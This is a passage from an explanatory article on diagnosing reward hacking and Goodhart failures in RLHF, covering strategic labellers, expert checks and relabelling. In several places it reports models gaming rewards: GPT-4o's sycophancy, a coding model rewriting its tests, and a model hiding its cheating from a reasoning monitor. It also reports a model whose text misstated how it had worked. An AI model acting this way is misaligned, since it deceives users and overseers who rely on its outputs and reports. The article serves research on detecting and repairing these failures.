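The user trial was not an independent check on the user ratings, because people who rate flattering answers highly may also prefer a flattering model in a trial. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts provided information that more user ratings would not have.

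OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reduce labeller error if users come to regret advice they initially liked, but it would not help with users who remain happy with harmful agreement.

Both posts are OpenAI's own account, and in the longer one the company calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the user-rating signal, so how much that signal contributed to the effect is unknown. It also did not report that GPT-4o targeted particular users or tried to influence its future training. Of the four variants, the episode looks more like causal Goodhart involving labeller error, because users' approval usually accompanies a good answer, but flattery can produce approval without improving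 the answer.

### People who label strategically

Labellers may also give labels they know to be false. Someone who wants a language model to favour a political view, for example, may choose every answer that supports it, regardless of quality. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport their preferences to influence the final policy.

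In their model, each labeller has their own reward function, and the developers want to maximise the labellers' average benefit. Suppose three people compare answer styles A and B, and the developers estimate in points how strongly each person prefers one to the other. One person prefers A by one point, and the other two each prefer B by one point.

| Reports | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Average | Median |
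|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Labeller 1 exaggerates | +3 | −1 | −1 | +0.33 | −1 |

If the developers use the average, exaggeration changes the result from B to A. The first labeller can exaggerate without a rating scale, just by choosing A more consistently than an honest person would. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point preference means choosing A in 73% of comparisons, and a three-point preference means choosing it in 95%.

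More comparisons from the same three people would only make the estimate of the false preference more precise.

A strategic labeller can do much more harm in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under an existing method for combining labellers' preferences, one strategic labeller among any number can make the resulting policy almost as bad as possible. In their example, this labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody. The honest labellers express no preference about that feature, so nothing offsets the false one.

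#### The price of removing the incentive

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method with k labellers achieves, in the worst case, no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. This limit holds even with unlimited labels.

The proof relies on a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory. In this form, every strategyproof voting rule either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options. Following one labeller can produce a policy that everyone else dislikes, and restricting the choice to two options can exclude everything people value. The result concerns the worst case, so a strategyproof method may do much better when labellers broadly agree.

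They can avoid this limit by also assuming that the policy can adjust the average level of each relevant feature independently of the others. For example, it must be able to make answers more detailed without making them less concise. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. It then allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimate.

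In the three-person example, exaggeration does not change the median, but the median also ignores honest differences in how strongly people prefer an option. If two people barely prefer B and one has good reason to strongly prefer A, the median still favours B.

The method is only approximately strategyproof. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, a labeller's possible gain from lying is at most proportional to

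κ√(d/n)

and the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons provide poor information about possible policies in general, and κ\* is larger when they provide poor information about the best policy. The second formula uses the largest κ\* among the labellers.

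Having each labeller judge more comparisons reduces both the incentive to lie and the second part of the shortfall. It doesn't change the first part, which depends on the number of labellers. Ten times as many labellers would cut the first part by about two-thirds, but each would need to judge 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The dependence on κ may be a problem for on-policy relabelling. The guarantee against lying requires each labeller's comparisons to be informative about a wide range of policies, but on-policy relabelling concentrates on the current policy's outputs. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a fixed set of comparisons, so they do not test repeated rounds of relabelling.

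#### Who gets to label what

Other methods treat false labels as corruption and assume that an attacker controls at most a certain fraction of the data. Whether that assumption holds depends partly on how developers assign comparisons to labellers. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 labellers want to promote a company's product. If developers assign comparisons at random, the group supplies about 5% of the labels on answers about the product. If labellers choose what to rate, the group could supply nearly all of those labels while contributing only a small share of the whole dataset.

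Having different people relabel the suspicious comparisons can repair this. As with expert audits, the developers would then need to remove the original labels or give them much less weight.

User ratings are especially vulnerable because users choose their own conversations and rate the answers they receive. Williams and colleagues point out that when a model remembers its users, someone could deliberately or accidentally train it to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile. Labellers who never saw conversations with such a profile could not correct this behaviour.

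## Telling the variants apart in a training run

A developer who sees the reward rise while the outputs get worse needs to know why before paying for new labels. Fresh labels show whether the reward model mispredicts its labellers' judgements, and expert checks show whether those judgements are wrong. Identifying the Goodhart variant requires further tests on edited answers, unusual outputs and the labellers.

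### Scores, labels and expert judgement

To measure model error, the developer asks labellers to compare a random sample of the current policy's outputs with outputs from the starting policy. If the reward model predicts that the new outputs will win 88% of these comparisons but they win only 55%, the reward model is overrating them. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error on the observed win rate is about three percentage points.

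These labels must be new, because the reward model has already fitted the old ones. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post in which Garrabrant proposed the four variants, similarly recommends guarding against regressional Goodhart by optimising with one measure and estimating the result with another whose errors are independent. The test cannot reveal the labellers' own mistakes, and a random sample will usually miss flaws that only rare prompts trigger.

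To measure labeller error, experts or a reliable automatic test must judge some of the same outputs. Agreement with the labellers is not enough, because their verdicts can match a flawed reward more closely than they match the truth. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward checked whether a program passed two simple tests. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward and 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with true correctness.

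Expert checks are expensive. For the ordinary judgements alone, Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of evaluators' time and paid up to $3 per reading question and $9 per program. Their correct answers came from existing datasets, but a developer with a new task would have to produce those answers. Having developers glance at a few outputs is cheaper, but Wen and colleagues warn that the outputs can mislead developers too.

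Experts can also miss a problem if they see only the final text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that nine raters could not reliably tell from a model's text whether it had read files one by one, as it said it would, or all in one batch. A log of the model's actions would have shown how it read them.

Combining right, wrong and missing answers into one average score can hide a collapse in accuracy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. They also logged a "true reward" of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. After training, the model rarely gave an answer in the required form, and the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. But the average true reward on the test questions fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because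 wrong answers also became rarer. Separately tracking accuracy and the share of questions answered reveals the collapse.

Sahoo and Shenk also calculated a "regret gap", the gain in the hand-written reward minus a scaled gain in the true reward. They set the scale from the first tenth of training, assuming the two rewards move together then. If the two are already unrelated, the scale is close to zero and the gap roughly equals the gain in the hand-written reward.

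### Editing one feature

To test for causal Goodhart, the developer changes one feature of an answer and checks how the score changes. A language model can do the rewriting, but it tends to change other features as well.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors. A reward model scores it −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrites the review to remove the opening vowel, it also corrects the typing errors, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

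To solve this, they rewrite the review a second time, restoring the vowel, and compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typing errors and score −5.6, so the vowel has no effect. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

They prove that the method is unbiased if rewriting has the same side effects whichever way the feature is changed, and if those side effects contribute to the score separately from the feature. Length may break the first condition, since a model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten it. Srivastava and colleagues, who train reward models on similar rewrites, also acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect.

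Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of measurement. This is a reason for caution about the correlations between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues found. But the method does not show how a policy will behave after training on the reward model, and it tests only features that someone has thought of.

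Labellers can then judge the same edited pairs, as described earlier, to show whether they share the preference.

### Distance from the training data

To test for extremal Goodhart, the developer groups the fresh comparisons by how far the outputs lie from the reward model's training data, for instance by length. If the reward model predicts 75% of choices correctly for answers of familiar length but only 40% for much longer ones, extremal Goodhart is a likely explanation. Similar accuracy at every distance suggests another cause. The test takes little extra work once the labels exist, but grouping by length may miss answers that are unusual in some other way.

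KL divergence is an easier way to measure distance, since it needs no labels. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that it combines every change in the policy into one number, whatever the direction. A policy can start flattering users while its KL divergence barely rises.

The survey describes other warning signs inside the models. Outputs that exploit the reward model can appear as outliers in its internal representations. When the policy starts to ignore the user's prompt, the strength of its final-layer activity can drop sharply. Checking for this drop takes little computation. Both checks require access to model internals, and neither shows whether labellers would like the outputs.

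### Changes in the labellers

Labellers may also change their standards between rounds. To check this, developers can set aside 300 early comparisons and mix them, unmarked, into each new batch the same labellers receive. Suppose 70% of choices favoured the plainer answer in the first round and 55% in the third. The comparisons are identical, so the labellers' standards must have changed. The check uses 300 labels a round that add little to the reward model's training, and some labellers may remember their earlier choices.

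The change could be a response to the policy's style, but tiredness or new instructions could also explain it. Recording how people work helps to separate these causes. For example, the evidence described earlier suggested that evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had not put in less effort. Each evaluator's error rate was also compared between the original and trained models. It was higher on the trained model for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in the programming experiment, so a few gullible evaluators could not explain the result. The study had no relabelling rounds, so it does not show whether standards drift over time.

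A group of labellers who consistently favour one product, or a policy that treats users differently according to how they rate it, would be stronger evidence of adversarial Goodhart than a change in labellers' standards. Standards can change without an agent pursuing its own goal, which the definition requires, and a policy can learn to mislead people whose standards never change.

### An invented case over three rounds

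Suppose a company trains a policy to answer tax questions and cares only whether the answers are correct. In each round, labellers compare 1,000 new answers with the starting policy's answers, and experts check 500 new answers. For simplicity, each new answer's reward score is higher than its rival's by the same amount. All the figures are invented.

| Round | Lead in reward score | Predicted win rate | Labellers' win rate | Expert accuracy |
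|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 55% | 74% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 77% | 68% | 72% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 75% | 74% | 61% |

In round one, the 33-point gap between the predicted and actual win rates is model error, so relabelling is a sensible response. The row does not show which variant of Goodhart's law produced the error. If the unexpected losses come mostly from answers longer than any in the training data, it is probably extremal Goodhart. If padding an answer raises its score but not its appeal to labellers, it is probably causal Goodhart. Small overestimates spread across all kinds of high-scoring answers suggest regressional Goodhart.

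By round two, relabelling has cut the gap to nine points. Expert accuracy is two points lower, but this may be due to chance, because with 500 answers per round the margin of error on the difference is more than five points.

In round three, the reward model predicts the labellers' win rate almost exactly, but expert accuracy has fallen by 11 points and is now below the starting policy's. These results suggest labeller error. The company should then ask the labellers which answers they believe are correct. Labellers who accept wrong answers as correct need more time, better evidence or expert help, while those who knowingly chose clear but wrong answers need different instructions.

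Without the last column, round three would look like the company's best result. But retraining fits the reward model to the labellers' choices, so the gap should shrink whether those choices are right or wrong. The model's errors can also cancel out in the average, because it may overrate some answers and underrate others by the same amount.

### How visible repairs can leave hidden flaws

Suppose 70% of the starting policy's answers are sound, 15% have a flaw that labellers notice, and 15% have a flaw that they miss. The first reward model scores both kinds of flawed answer one point above sound ones. If the KL penalty has strength β = 1, then 46% of the optimal policy's answers are sound, 27% have the flaw that labellers notice, and 27% have the flaw that they miss.

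After relabelling, the reward model scores an answer with the visible flaw one point below a sound answer. If training restarts from the original policy, visible flaws fall to 5% of answers, while hidden flaws rise to 35% and sound answers rise to 60%, so accuracy improves.

Accuracy falls only if answers with hidden flaws gain an advantage over sound ones. Relabelling can create that advantage if labellers prefer the answers with hidden flaws. If they prefer them by two points and the new reward model learns this preference, answers with hidden flaws rise to 59% and sound answers fall to 38%.

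Limited effort could have a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into the uncovered qualities than is ideal, and usually puts in less.

In their model, suppose that three equally important qualities each grow with the square root of the effort spent on them, and that the evaluation and the designers' true goal influence the agent equally. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, an agent with 90 units of effort spends 60 on that quality and 15 on each of the others. If the evaluation also covers the second, the agent spends 40 on each of the first two and 10 on the third. Total quality rises slightly, but the uncovered quality gets a third less effort than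 before.

There is some evidence of this pattern in practice. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs. The trained model made fewer of these easily spotted errors, but evaluators approved more of its wrong programs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which an AI monitor detected cheating by reading a coding model's written reasoning. When the monitor became part of training, the model could learn to keep cheating while hiding its intent.

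Neither experiment tested human relabelling over several rounds, and no published experiment appears to have tracked expert accuracy in that setting, so the idea that relabelling gradually replaces visible flaws with hidden ones remains a conjecture. Wang and Huang motivate their model by saying that each fix tends to be followed by new gaming, but they do not test this. The survey says that policies and evaluators often settle on shared blind spots. One of the two papers it cites for this is the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, which could not include flaws that the labeller missed.

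### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart is not really Goodhart's law. In the basketball example, height predicts ability as well among the tallest players as among the rest, so the relationship has not broken down. The post would reserve the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

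The objection is persuasive for normally distributed error but weaker for heavy-tailed error, which can make further selection useless or harmful, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also notes. So only some cases of regressional Goodhart fit the original law.

Researchers also use the term "regressional" loosely. *The Compliance Gap* applies it to a failure in which the reward depends on text that does not reveal what the model did. Recording the model's actions would help more with this failure than adding human labels, and stronger selection is not the main problem.

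The same post accepts the "adversarial" category but objects that it is too broad. It suggests dividing it, for example by separating rewards whose highest score belongs to the wrong behaviour from rewards that merely encourage bad steps along the way. In a reply, David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the 2018 paper, says the paper already described this category as less clear than the others. He adds that his later work traces every failure involving several agents to failures that can occur with one, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

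New labels can help when an agent exploits a fixed reward model, but they may not help when the agent makes its outputs harder to judge. Wang and Huang make a similar distinction and suggest that agents move from the first behaviour to the second once they become capable enough. They support this claim with only a partial formal analysis and call it a conjecture.

The post's third complaint is that the taxonomy defines some variants statistically but the adversarial one by the presence of an agent, which makes it hard to show that the categories are complete or do not overlap. The post largely withdraws this complaint because no single formal description seems to fit every case. The categories do overlap, though, since *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that an adversary may take advantage of extremal Goodhart. In a related example from *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, people's deference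 to someone with power can look adversarial or regressional, depending on whether they are deliberately trying to influence that person.

Developers can ask how the link between score and quality broke and, separately, whether an agent will respond to the repair.

### When answers grow too long

Developers need an experiment to tell whether excessive length is a case of causal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that causal Goodhart disappears if one selects cases where the measure is already high instead of raising it. Developers can therefore compare long answers from the starting policy with equally long answers from the trained policy.

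| Finding | Likely diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers dislike very long answers from either policy, but the reward model has seen only shorter ones | Extremal | Compare new long answers with earlier short ones |
| Labellers like the starting policy's long answers but not the trained policy's padded ones | Causal | Train on pairs that separate length from content |
| Labellers prefer padded answers, but experts do not | Labeller error | Change the instructions or the judges |
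| Labellers, experts and designers all prefer the longer answers | No failure | None |

The first comparison may be impossible if the starting policy almost never writes such long answers. More than one diagnosis can be correct at once. For example, a reward model might score longer answers higher because they contained more information in its training data, and then keep doing so at lengths far beyond any in that data.

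The length failure that Sahoo and Shenk observed needs a different test. Their reward kept rising with response length up to about 308 words, more than the model could fit into its limit of 256 tokens, and the required answer came last. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or it may have run out of space. They suggest testing again with a higher limit. New human labels would not change this reward, because it was a fixed formula.

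### Sorting failures by what the policy exploits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts failures by their target instead of their cause:

- Feature-level failures exploit surface qualities such as length or flattery.
- Representation-level failures use shortcuts that earn the same reward as real work, such as invented reasoning for a guessed answer.
- Evaluator-level failures exploit the blind spots of a reward model or judge.
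- Environment-level failures interfere with the tests, logs or tools that the evaluation relies on.

This classification works better when a coding model rewrites the tests it has to pass. Calling the failure "environment-level" makes it clear that developers should protect the test files. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, the same failure could count as causal, because the model changes the measure directly, or as adversarial, but neither label makes that repair as clear.

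The survey's sorting is less useful for excessive length, which it classes as a feature-level problem even though the table above gives three different repairs for it. The Goodhart variants show more clearly which new comparisons the reward model needs.

Neither system is enough to decide whether to ask the same labellers again. A reward model that overrates invented quotations has an evaluator-level flaw whether or not the labellers notice that the quotations are invented, but their new labels will correct it only if they notice.
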